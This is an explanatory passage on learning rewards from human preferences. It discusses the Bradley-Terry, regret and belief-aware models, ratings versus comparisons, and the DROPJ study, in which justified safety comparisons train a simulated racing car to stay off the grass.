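Knox and colleagues give an example in which the size of a reward determines whether a risk is worth taking. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. On average, the risky action earns more than the safe one if the win is 11, but less if it is 9. People who always choose the clip with the higher reward will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so their answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. If errors followed the logistic curve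 exactly, people would prefer the safe clip to the winning one about once in 60,000 answers when the win is 11 and once in 8,100 when it is 9, a difference too small to detect in any realistic set of answers.

One remedy is to ask people how large the gap between two clips' scores should be. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) used a small grid with one good route, one bad route and one slightly worse than the bad one. Even with all three pairs compared, the scores from the standard formula did not show that the good route was far better than the other two. They then had the person state roughly how large the gaps should be relative to each other, and subtracted a margin from the preferred clip's score. With a margin of 2 and totals of 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted probability of choosing the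 preferred clip falls to 26.9%, so training keeps widening the gap. Graded labels derived from people's reasons can serve a similar purpose.

### What the formula assumes about people

The formula scores a clip by adding up the scores of its steps. Suppose a car in a 60-step clip drives briskly, scoring 1 per step, but hits a cyclist in one of them. In a second clip of the same length, the car drives slowly and safely, scoring 0.4 per step for a total of 24. The safe clip ranks higher only if the collision step scores below −35. If the model has learned a score of −30, it predicts a 99.3% chance that people will choose the clip with the collision. More comparisons can correct that, but in 600-step clips the collision would have to score below −359. No fixed score can represent the view that no amount of good driving makes up for hitting a cyclist, because the total from a long enough run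 will always outweigh it.

When clips differ in length, Papadimitriou and Brown use the average score per step instead of the total. This keeps long clips from being favoured just for their length, but it also reduces the effect of rare disasters. A crash scored at −50 lowers the average of a 10-step clip by 5, but that of a 100-step clip by only 0.5.

People may not judge a clip by adding up its steps. *PREFAB* (2026), a study of how people rate their own emotions, describes the peak-end rule, that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Applying this rule to clips of a machine is a guess. If it holds for recordings of a car, a near miss in the last second of a clip will count for more than the same near miss followed by ten seconds of calm driving. The model has to give both near misses the same score, and that score will depend partly on where the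 system cut the clips. The rule could also lead people to ignore small dangers in a clip that contains a large one. If they call two clips equal because both contain a serious collision, although one also contains three scrapes, the model learns to give scrapes no penalty.

The logistic curve also assumes that errors become rarer as the difference between clips grows. Bewley and Lecue replace it with the normal curve from Thurstone's 1927 model, which makes the same assumption, and note that the two often behave similarly in practice. For safety, the visibility of the danger may matter more than the size of the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the edge of the picture and 40% of viewers fail to notice. If those viewers split evenly and everyone else picks the safe clip, 80% choose correctly, and the basic formula gives a gap of 1.4. The scratched door, which everyone could see,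 had a gap of 4.6, so the model would treat endangering the pedestrian as the milder fault. Changing the curve or the assumed rate of random answers doesn't solve this, because the errors come from what people failed to see.

The formula also assumes that one set of scores describes everyone who answers. In Bradley and Terry's roast pork example, pooling the two judges' answers gives the first diet a score 0.4 below its rivals. Taken separately, one judge would put it 2.2 below and the other 0.8 above. Suppose that 70% of the people comparing driving clips like a car that overtakes closely, because it saves time, and 30% regard it as dangerous. The model learns a mild preference for close overtaking, as if everyone had found the choice nearly even. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues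 (2025) cite evidence that people who label language models' answers often interpret the same principles differently. They suggest treating people's judgements as survey measurements, which depend on how the question is asked.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues dispute the idea that people add up what happens within a clip. They propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount of future reward that the agent gives up by acting worse than it could have. Let V* be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from a given situation onwards. If chance plays no part, then

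regret = V*(start of clip) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end of clip)]

A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret, however bad its starting situation. The method is otherwise the same, but the logistic function now takes the difference in regret as its input.

Their illustration is a safety case. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that is already about to crash escapes with a scraped bumper. Some constructed values show how the two models differ:

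| | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V* at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| V* at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Someone who judges by rewards alone would prefer the first clip with a probability of 99.3%, because nothing bad has happened yet. Someone who judges by regret would almost certainly prefer the second. Using regret thus helps with short clips that stop before the accident or start when the agent is already in trouble. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret would identify the best behaviour, including in the gamble and in tasks that can end early. In the gamble, however, people would have to prefer a clip in which the agent took a sensible risk and lost over one in which it played safe.

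To test how people choose between clips, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination. Arriving earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, with small costs and bonuses on the way. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted the answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the person's answer a probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward, so it was the better model but left much unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people also tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, which summed reward can't explain.

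The regret model also produced a near-optimal policy more often when trained on roughly 20 to 90 comparisons. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. The experiment is limited as evidence about safety because Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Their data therefore can't show how often people misjudge the worst event in the game.

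#### The objection from mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often have wrong beliefs about the environment, and that one purpose of AI systems is to help where people can't work out the best decision. Suppose somebody prefers a clip in which a car approaches an icy junction quickly, because they wrongly think it can stop on ice. If an algorithm correctly predicts that the car will slide, and is designed on the assumption that the person expects this too, it will infer that the person wants the car to slide.

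Marklund and Van Roy's alternative adds the person's estimate of the reward still to come to the rewards in the clip, and learns both from the person's answers. The estimate can then account for the wrong belief about ice, leaving the reward for avoiding collisions intact. They prove that this method recovers the person's goals under two assumptions, one being that the person's choices between clips match their preferences about how they imagine each clip continuing. In their simulations, it recovered the reward even when beliefs were mistaken. The model also works if people only add up rewards, whereas the summed-reward formula generally fails if people look ahead. *SP3O* (2026) similarly counts the rewards in the clip and the value of its last state and action.

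The models also differ in how they treat luck. If a car runs a red light and meets nobody, a person who judges the clip by results and future prospects will see little wrong with it. A person who judges by regret will reject it, because running the light was a bad decision regardless of the outcome. The second judgement is usually more useful for safety, since the same decision could cause a crash another time.

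#### Changing the answers to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether people could learn to answer in the way an algorithm assumes. They trained volunteers to calculate either summed reward or regret, with ten people in each group. Both groups' answers moved significantly towards the model they had learned, but only the training in regret led to better learned rewards. When volunteers then judged clips from an unfamiliar game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the answers significantly in only some settings. Asking which clip is "safer" instead of "better" may therefore change how people judge a clip as well as what they judge it on.

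The dispute also affects how much can be learned from experiments with simulated labels. These labels usually come from adding up a known reward over each clip. In their work on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid doing this for short clips because the results don't match human judgements. They simulate comparisons of complete runs instead. If chance plays no part and the runs start and end in the same state, summed reward and regret produce the same label, but each label then covers hundreds or thousands of steps.

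## Comparisons set against scalar rewards and ratings

A reward model trained on comparisons has no zero point and measures the size of rewards only roughly. A person who scored each clip could in principle supply a zero point and more exact sizes. The usual argument for comparisons is that people compare clips more consistently than they score them, that comparisons keep the information training needs, and that the human time required is manageable. Researchers have tested whether comparisons keep this information and recorded how much time people spend, but the claim about consistency rests largely on what researchers report from experience.

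### What "scalar feedback" can mean

A scalar is a single number, but papers use "scalar feedback" for signals with little in common:

| Signal | Source | Example in driving | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward or cost | A formula the designer writes | −1 for each step on the grass | Every step |
| Numerical rating | A person | 7 out of 10 | Clips or moments that the person watches |
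| Category label | A person | "Good" or "unsafe" | Clips or moments that the person watches |

An objection to one kind of signal may not apply to the others. People's inconsistency is a reason to distrust ratings, but a reward formula always gives the same score to the same step. However, the formula can omit a hazard that any human rater would notice.

Category labels can work like coarse ratings. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) have people put each clip in a class, such as "very bad" or "very good", and train a reward model on the classes. Labels can also be used only for safety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a system that trains its main reward model on comparisons and a separate safety model on judgements of single examples. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared preferences with category labels for safety.

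### Whether people compare more consistently than they score

Christiano and colleagues say they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They give no figures for this.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that people's numerical scores can be poorly calibrated, vary more from person to person than comparisons do, and depend on the order in which the examples appear. For example, someone who gives the first drive 9 out of 10 has little room left to score a much better one that follows.

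*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes the same problem in scores that people give while watching an agent live, and proposes turning the scores into comparisons. The method compares scores that a person gave close together. If someone becomes stricter over an hour, a 6 at the start and a 6 at the end mean different things, but two scores given seconds apart reflect nearly the same standard. The method then combines the reward models learned from different people.

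People also make mistakes when they compare. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts in reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools. They got 12.8% of their answers wrong when comparing ordinary pairs and 10.8% wrong when comparing groups of clips, and nearly all of them gave more answers with the group tool. Agents trained on the group tool's feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for ordinary pairs. The study didn't collect ratings, so it doesn't test comparisons against them, but it shows that the way people make comparisons affects the result a good deal.

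Some evidence favours ratings. White and colleagues report that people found rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparing. They point out that two similar clips are hard to compare, so people take longer and may answer wrongly. However, ratings that are easier to give are not necessarily more consistent.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips of one or two simulated robots, 100 clips per robot. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They chose their own number of rating classes, which ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar task rewards. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about things the task reward leaves out. It could also be inconsistency, and one way to tell would be to have the same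 person rate the same clip twice. The study did not include a group that compared clips.

### What the 2017 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons retain enough information to train an agent. They hid the task reward from the agent and used it only to measure results. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The reward learned from comparisons may have been easier to train on, because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

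People's answers ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where people's answers were clearly more useful. Telling people to give priority to the robot standing upright apparently helped it learn more than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright did.

Seven Atari games needed more answers, 5,500 per game, and the results were mixed. In most games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse. Often they worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The agent trained on people's answers failed at Qbert, but in Enduro, a driving game where the player has to overtake other cars, it did better than an agent trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes a car, so it learns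 little from the score at first, but people gave credit for any progress towards passing.

These results are strong for their time, but each human result comes from a single training run, while the results for simulated labels and true rewards are averages of three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers instead of a contractor. All the scores measure task success, so they don't show whether comparisons convey safety equally well.

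#### Why the scale of the reward matters

Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons, using squared error as the loss. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though totals contain all the information in comparisons and more. On Atari the two often gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

They attribute the result on the robot tasks to the scale of the rewards, which varied a lot. Take three constructed clips:

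| Clip | True total | Model's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The model has clips 1 and 2 in the wrong order, but almost all of the loss comes from clip 3, which it already ranks correctly, so training will reduce the loss on clip 3 first. With comparisons, the loss is practically zero for clip 3 against either of the others and 1.31 for clip 2 against clip 1, so training focuses on the pair that is in the wrong order. An agent that can so far produce only clips like 1 and 2 needs the model to rank those two correctly in order to improve.

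In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues clipped the rewards, which in effect left only their signs. Each step then counts as −1, 0 or 1, so the total for a 25-step clip lies between −25 and 25, and no single clip can dominate the loss. This removes the advantage that comparisons had on the robot tasks. Clipping the rewards wouldn't have suited those tasks, where the size of the reward matters.

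The effect could be reversed for safety. If clip 3 showed a crash with a total of −1,000, the squared error would make the model learn the size of that penalty first, whereas comparisons would only teach it that the crash is worse than the other clips. Clipping would give a scratch and a fatal crash the same penalty of −1.

The test also provides little evidence about human ratings. The numbers came from the true reward, so they had no human error. A rating from 1 to 10 has a fixed range, so it can't vary in scale as the robot rewards did.

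### Whether comparisons make learning harder in theory

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, studied the second premise mathematically. They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that learns from comparisons needs no more practice in its environment than one that receives a reward. Their proof uses a procedure that sits between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

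1. The procedure records one run of random behaviour as a fixed reference. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions.
2. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new run, the procedure checks how much better each remaining candidate rates that run than the reference. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns that difference as the reward and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, people compare the new run with the reference many times. The share who prefer the new run gives the difference in reward, for example through the Bradley-Terry formula.
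4. The procedure drops the candidates that no longer fit the answers.

The number of questions people must answer depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate it has to be, not on how long the agent practises. Asking about every run would take far more human time. Learning the whole reward before training starts would require data on everything a good policy later encounters, and the Pong agents of 2017 lacked that data.

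The proof has three main conditions. The true reward must be one of the candidates. The learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in the reward, which Wang and colleagues show is easy to arrange. The curve that links the difference in reward to people's choices must be known and never flat, so that a larger difference always leads a noticeably larger share of people to choose the higher-reward option.

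The last condition conflicts with the first premise in the case for comparisons. Wang and colleagues prove that if people always pick the better clip, the best policy can be impossible to identify, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble. The theory holds only if people sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer of them as the difference between the clips grows.

The number of questions can also become very large. In their bound, it grows with 1/α², where α is the lowest slope of the curve over the possible differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this slope shrinks exponentially as the largest possible difference increases, so 1/α² is about 23,000 when that difference is 5 and about 485 million when it is 10. These figures come from a worst-case upper bound, so they don't predict what a real project would need. But total rewards can vary widely when long runs may include both good driving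 and a severe crash, and the theory guarantees little in such cases.

The proof makes two assumptions that are hard to meet with real people. The first is that repeated answers about a pair are independent, but a person who sees the same two clips a hundred times will probably give the same answer each time. Asking a hundred different people avoids this, but then some of the variation in answers comes from disagreement about what is good. The second is that the runs are real ones the agent has produced, because Wang and colleagues doubt that people can judge artificial ones. So the proof doesn't cover clips from a learned simulator, and it doesn't show that the agent can learn to avoid an accident without having one first.

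Some preferences don't fit any reward. For example, a person might prefer clip A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by looking for a policy that people would prefer to any other at least half the time, and show how to find one with methods for two-player games. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) presents an algorithm that doesn't train a reward model, and concludes that learning from human feedback "is almost no harder than classic RL".

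Comparisons also have a theoretical advantage over demonstrations and over corrections, in which a person improves on one of the agent's runs. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons rule out more reward functions. A comparison can rank any two runs, while a demonstration or correction only shows that one run is at least as good as others from the same starting point. The proof covers the case where every possible comparison is available, so it doesn't establish which kind of feedback is best when a person has time for only fifty answers.

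### The time and information in one answer

In the 2017 experiments, the 5,500 answers for an Atari game took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing in an Atari run. For the backflip, OpenAI reports that the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time while a person compared clips. The researchers took two hours to write a backflip reward by hand, more than twice as long as the comparisons took, and the result was less elegant. This is a single example, and the people who wrote the reward had also developed the comparison method.

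*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) points out that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. The person has to watch both clips to make that choice. A rating in five classes can carry up to 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) and requires watching only one clip. White and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to say that A is better than B but both are bad, which ratings can express and a comparison can't.

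Mistakes reduce these figures. If people answer 12.8% of comparisons wrongly, as the experts did, each comparison carries about 0.45 bits. If five rating classes are equally common and a wrong rating is equally likely to fall in any of the other four, a rating that is right half the time carries only 0.32 bits. It would have to be right about 56% of the time to match the comparison. Real mistakes probably fall mostly in the next class up or down, which would lose less information. The choice between ratings and comparisons therefore depends partly on how consistent people are, which is the premise with the least evidence.

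People can also show how much better one clip is than the other, which a plain choice leaves out. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) collects some of this information with a slider. In two user studies, rewards learned from ten slider answers predicted further answers better than rewards learned from ten plain choices. But people also gave the further answers with the slider, which may have favoured that method.

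Yang and colleagues ask people for a sentence instead of a choice between two clips. A person watches one clip and says, for example, that the robot should move farther from the stove. A network estimates what the improved run would be like, having been trained beforehand on pairs of runs and descriptions of how they differ. The reward model then learns that the improved run is better than the one shown and than the runs that other sentences would have produced. Ten people tried this with a real robot arm. They rated the results 23.9% higher on average than those from comparisons, and the method was 11.3% more time-efficient. The sentence also identifies the hazard, which is useful for safety.

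### Direct tests of ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues found in 2023 that ratings could produce better agents than comparisons, with both simulated and human labels. In their simulations, the results depended on the number of rating classes. Five or six classes beat comparisons for a two-legged walker. For a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons, and more made the results worse.

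In 2026, Kharyal and colleagues ran a larger test on six simulated robot tasks, comparing their own rating method, R4, with White's method and three methods that learn from comparisons. Every method received the same number of labels. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others on three tasks and reached a higher final reward on four.

The labels were computed from the true reward without errors. This favours ratings, because each one carried its full information and the experiments did not test whether people can rate reliably. Counting labels instead of clips favours comparisons, because a person would have to watch two clips to give a comparison but only one to give a rating. R4 also chose clips and timed its questions in its own way, although it did about as well without these additions on two of three tasks.

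R4 uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their learned totals, and adjusts the scores until the ranking matches the classes. In effect, this turns ratings into many comparisons. If a person puts 100 clips into five classes of 20, the classes imply an order for 4,000 pairs. But R4 does not use the fact that the person called some clips bad, so its scores, like those learned from comparisons, have no zero point. White's method sets boundaries between the classes, but it also pulls all the clips in a class towards the same total. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can rule out the reward the person has in mind.

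*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments, three of them driving tasks. The six were comparisons of clips, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons of clips across the environments, and the two kinds based on groups generally did best. Metz and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior.

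All the labels in the study were simulated. With added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both moved further from the true reward than those learned from scores for groups. But the noise was chosen to be comparable across the types of feedback, so the test couldn't show whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare. The study also left out pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards, which people find hardest to compare. How closely a learned reward agreed with the true one was not a reliable guide to how well the agent performed. In one environment the agreement was high but the agent did poorly, while in another the agreement was lower but the agent did nearly as well as an expert.

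### Hazards that a sensor can measure

Some hazards can be detected without human judgment. A car can measure its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead, so a designer can assign a cost of 1 to every step on which the gap is under two seconds. This formula covers every step, has a zero point and a unit, and avoids rater fatigue. To learn the same rule from comparisons, a network would have to infer from people's choices that the gap matters, and those choices still wouldn't show the boundary between safe and unsafe driving.

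In the 2017 robot tasks, the true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, so the 700 comparisons per task taught the agents what a short formula already expressed. The tasks were good tests because the researchers could check the result, but nobody needed comparisons to specify these rewards. The original rewards also penalised large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see a torque. If large torques could damage a real robot, a sensor would detect the ones that a person comparing clips would miss.

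A designer who writes a formula for safety still has to judge where danger begins. A two-second following gap may be enough on a dry road but too short on ice. The designer can use formulas for speed and distance and reserve human comparisons for overtaking and lane changes, which are much harder to put into a formula.

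## What a preference says about safety

Suppose a person watches two driving clips and picks the slower car. They may have noticed the faster car touching the grass, or they may simply like calm driving. A plain comparison records the same answer either way. Some researchers therefore ask people about safety directly, or ask them to explain their choice. Others collect ordinary preferences from many people and look for what those people have in common.

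### Four judgements on the same pair

An overall preference records which clip a person likes better. It mixes safety with progress, comfort and taste, and the person doesn't state how much each counted. In a comparison on safety alone, the person picks the safer clip, regardless of progress. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, similarly collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. A safety label marks a single clip as safe or unsafe. A justification gives the reason for a comparison, for example that one car drove onto the grass.

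The four judgements come apart on hard cases:

| Judgement | Fast clip that touches the grass, slow clean clip | Two clips on the grass, one for longer | Car standing still, car taking a bend well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | The bend |
| Comparison on safety alone | The slow clip | The clip with less time on the grass | Equal, or the car standing still |
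| Safety label | Unsafe, safe | Both unsafe | Both safe |
| Comparison with justification | The slow clip, because of the grass | Equal, if any contact with grass counts as unsafe | The bend, for a reason other than safety |

In the first case, a person who picks the fast clip may think the extra distance was worth a moment on the grass. They aren't claiming the clip is safer.

When both clips are unsafe, an overall preference can reward unsafe behaviour. If the person picks the car that got further, and that car also spent more time on the grass, training raises the score for driving on grass. Safety labels avoid this, but they don't show which clip was worse. A comparison on safety alone shows which was worse, but not that both were unsafe.

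A car that stands still is hard to fault on safety, so a model trained only on safety judgements may rate it as highly as good driving. This matters less if the agent also has a task reward for progress. Without one, people have to consider progress as well as safety when they compare clips.

### How DROPJ asks for a reason

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested several of these judgements with real people. Their method, DROPJ, has no task reward, and the Car Racing reward served only to measure the results. DROPJ works as follows:

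1. The researchers drove 600 runs of 1,000 steps each, mostly safely but with some deliberate mistakes, and trained a learned simulator on the recordings. The simulator compresses each image into 32 numbers and predicts how they change after each action.
2. A person drives in the simulator for ten runs of about 30 seconds each, and goes onto the grass on purpose in some of them.
3. The program draws pairs of 20-step clips at random from these runs. The person says whether each clip is safe. Only if both are safe does the person say which is better, or that they are equal.
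4. A reward model trains on the answers.
5. The car then drives in the original game by planning, as in ReQueST. Every four steps, the planner tries 15 sequences of actions, each 15 steps long, and the car carries out the first four actions of the best one.

The person drove in the simulator for five minutes in total. Generating clips with ReQueST's method took the computer more than three minutes per clip.

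The program turns each answer into a label between 0 and 1, which is the weight on the first clip in the cross-entropy loss:

| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | No question | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | No question | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | No question | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 |

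The person comparing the clips never writes down a reason, so the program infers it from the two safety labels. If one clip is unsafe, the reason for rejecting it is safety. If both are safe, the reason must be something else, such as speed. For example, a car that has barely moved counts as safe but loses to a car that takes a bend well, and the better clip gets a label of only 0.75.

People could also skip a pair, for example when the simulator's images were too distorted to judge. Kazantzidis and colleagues told them to skip pairs in which one car was leaving the road and the other was returning to it. The researchers regarded both clips as unsafe and didn't want to favour either, but feared that calling them equal would mislead the reward model. The model therefore never learned from such pairs that returning to the road is better than leaving it.

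### What the reasons changed

The study compared DROPJ with three alternatives: plain comparisons that allowed ties, plain comparisons that did not, and category labels for single steps, like those in ReQueST. All four methods used clips that a person had made by driving in the simulator.

| Feedback | Average time per answer | Answers behind the best model | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 1.66 s | 2,205 | 61 min |
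| Comparisons without ties | 7.09 s | 500 | 59 min |
| Comparisons with ties | 7.36 s | 500 | 62 min |
| Comparisons with justifications | 7.88 s | 500 | 66 min |

After 20 minutes of feedback, all three kinds of comparison gave a considerably higher return than category labels did for the same amount of human time. Only comparisons with justifications clearly reduced driving on the grass, and this took about 40 minutes of feedback. The best model trained with justifications (DROPJ) drove on the grass significantly less than the best models trained on comparisons without ties (p = 0.0036) and with ties (p = 0.0215). It slowed down for bends, while the other models often did not and sometimes ran onto the grass or spun out.

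The extra safety reduced the return. The best DROPJ model averaged a return of 2,097 and spent no time on the grass, while the best model from comparisons with ties averaged 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps there. DROPJ's return was significantly lower than the return from comparisons with ties (p = 0.0058), but not significantly different from the return from comparisons without ties (p = 0.1624).

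These tests compare ten drives by each method's best model. They show that the models drove differently, but not how much the results would change if the models were retrained or someone else gave the answers.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed the environment after training. On a narrower road, the car trained with justifications still tried to stay on the tarmac, even if it had to stop at very sharp turns. Changing the colour of either the grass or the road did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger.

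### How a label sets the size of a gap

The result is surprising at first, because the plain comparisons already favoured safe driving, as the instructions told people to prefer a car that stayed on the road to one on the grass. For two safe clips, the right answer was the same with justifications as with ties. The justifications therefore added little about which clip was better. They mainly showed which preferences had nothing to do with safety, and DROPJ gave those a weaker label.

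The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability P equals the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when the gap between the two clips' total scores is

gap = ln(label / (1 − label))

For a label of 0.75, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the model predicts a larger gap, training narrows it. No finite gap fits a label of 1, so training keeps widening the predicted gap, but ever more slowly.

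In the earlier driving model, each new tile scores w and each step on the grass scores g. As before, clip A has five tiles, clip B has seven tiles and two steps on the grass, and clip C has seven tiles and no grass. Preferring C to A is harmless, so its label is 0.75, and the best fit is 2w = 1.10, or w = 0.55. Preferring A to B is about safety, so its label is 1, and training keeps lowering g. Once g is below −1.92, even a car that covers 12 tiles with two steps on the grass scores less than clip A. With plain comparisons, both labels are 1, so training also keeps raising w, and the labels do not make the grass penalty grow faster than the reward for a tile.

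A car gets the same weaker label, 0.75, whether it beats the other car by one tile or beats a car that stands still, so the model learns less about how much progress matters. This may explain part of the lost return.

Calling two unsafe clips equal also has a drawback. Suppose both cars cover the same number of tiles, but one spends two steps on the grass and the other six. In the two-score model, their totals are equal only if g is zero, so this label weakens the penalty learned from the safety labels.

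Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the study, trained further models with other labels. These are some of the results:

| Label for harmless preferences | Label for safety | Mean return | Steps on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
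| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1,082 | 21.4% |

The first row is the same as plain comparisons with ties. With the safety label at 1, any weaker label for harmless preferences made the car safer. But lowering the safety label to 0.9 made the car less safe than it was with plain comparisons, even though the best gap for safety (2.20) was still twice the best gap for harmless preferences.

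#### What the theorem shows

Kazantzidis and colleagues give a theorem that reward models trained with justifications prioritise safety over other goals, provided that the safety label is higher than the harmless one. The proof relies on how strongly each answer pushes the model during training, which is the difference between P and the label. When the model gives both clips equal odds, P is 0.5, so the strength is 0.5 for a safety label of 1 and 0.25 for a harmless label of 0.75.

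This argument concerns training pressure and doesn't guarantee anything about how the car will drive. It applies to pairs on which the model is undecided. If the model gives the better of two safe clips only a 5% chance of being preferred, that pair pushes with a strength of 0.70, more than an undecided safety pair. The total pressure also depends on how many pairs of each kind there are. Even a good reward model can lead to unsafe driving if the simulator predicts badly or the planner tries too few sequences. The last two rows of the table meet the theorem's condition, and in both the car spent more time on the grass than with plain comparisons.

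### Several hazards at once

Kazantzidis and colleagues made the game harder by adding potholes, which slow the car, and other cars it can hit. Here the person names the most serious reason for a choice, and the designer sets a separate label for each reason. Answers took 8.66 seconds with potholes and 9.07 seconds with both hazards. The number of comparisons rose from 500 to 1,000 and then 1,500.

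With potholes alone, a weaker label for harmless preferences again reduced driving on grass and over potholes, and raised the return, partly because the car got stuck less often. The designer could also shift the balance between hazards. Lowering the pothole label from 1 to 0.95 produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and lowering the grass label instead had the opposite effect.

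When other cars were added, weaker labels for harmless preferences no longer gave a clear benefit. The agent hit fewer cars but drove over more grass and potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that people had rejected clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it didn't hit anything before the clip ended. These answers counted as ordinary preferences because there was no contact, so the weaker label reduced the influence of the warnings they contained. A narrow definition of "unsafe" can therefore lose safety information that an overall preference includes.

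Hazards can also affect each other. When the label for collisions was slightly lower, at 0.98, the agent hit more cars, as expected. It also hit more potholes, because collisions often pushed it into them.

### Wrong answers and a second opinion

Kazantzidis and colleagues changed some of the answers at random to test how much mistakes matter. With 60% of the answers on harmless pairs wrong, DROPJ lost some return but still drove on the grass very little, while plain comparisons gave much worse results. These mistakes do limited damage in DROPJ because they change a label only from 0.75 to 0.25. Mistakes on critical pairs, in which at least one clip is unsafe, did more harm. DROPJ was somewhat robust to up to 10% wrong answers on these pairs, but safety broke down beyond about 15%.

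The 60% of harmless answers and the 15% of critical answers represent similar numbers of answers, because most pairs were critical. Two people judged a set of 600 pairs, and both skipped 172. The other 428 were made up of 325 critical pairs and 103 harmless ones. If the training pairs were divided in the same way, 60% of the harmless answers would be about 14% of all answers, and 15% of the critical ones would be about 11%.

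One person gave the original answers, and the second person's answers are the study's only evidence of how far people agree. When both answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 critical pairs (2%) and 22 of 97 harmless pairs (23%). They could also skip pairs, and on another 32 critical pairs one skipped and the other answered. Counting those, they failed to agree on 38 of 325 critical pairs (12%). Many of the difficult cases happened close to the edge of the road, such as when a car drifted towards the grass and quickly corrected itself.

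A model trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass, and its average return of 2,086 was not significantly different. But it drove close to the edge slightly more often. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this is because the second person mostly treated borderline cases as safe, while the first called them unsafe or skipped them. This suggests that two people who follow the same instructions can teach different safety margins.

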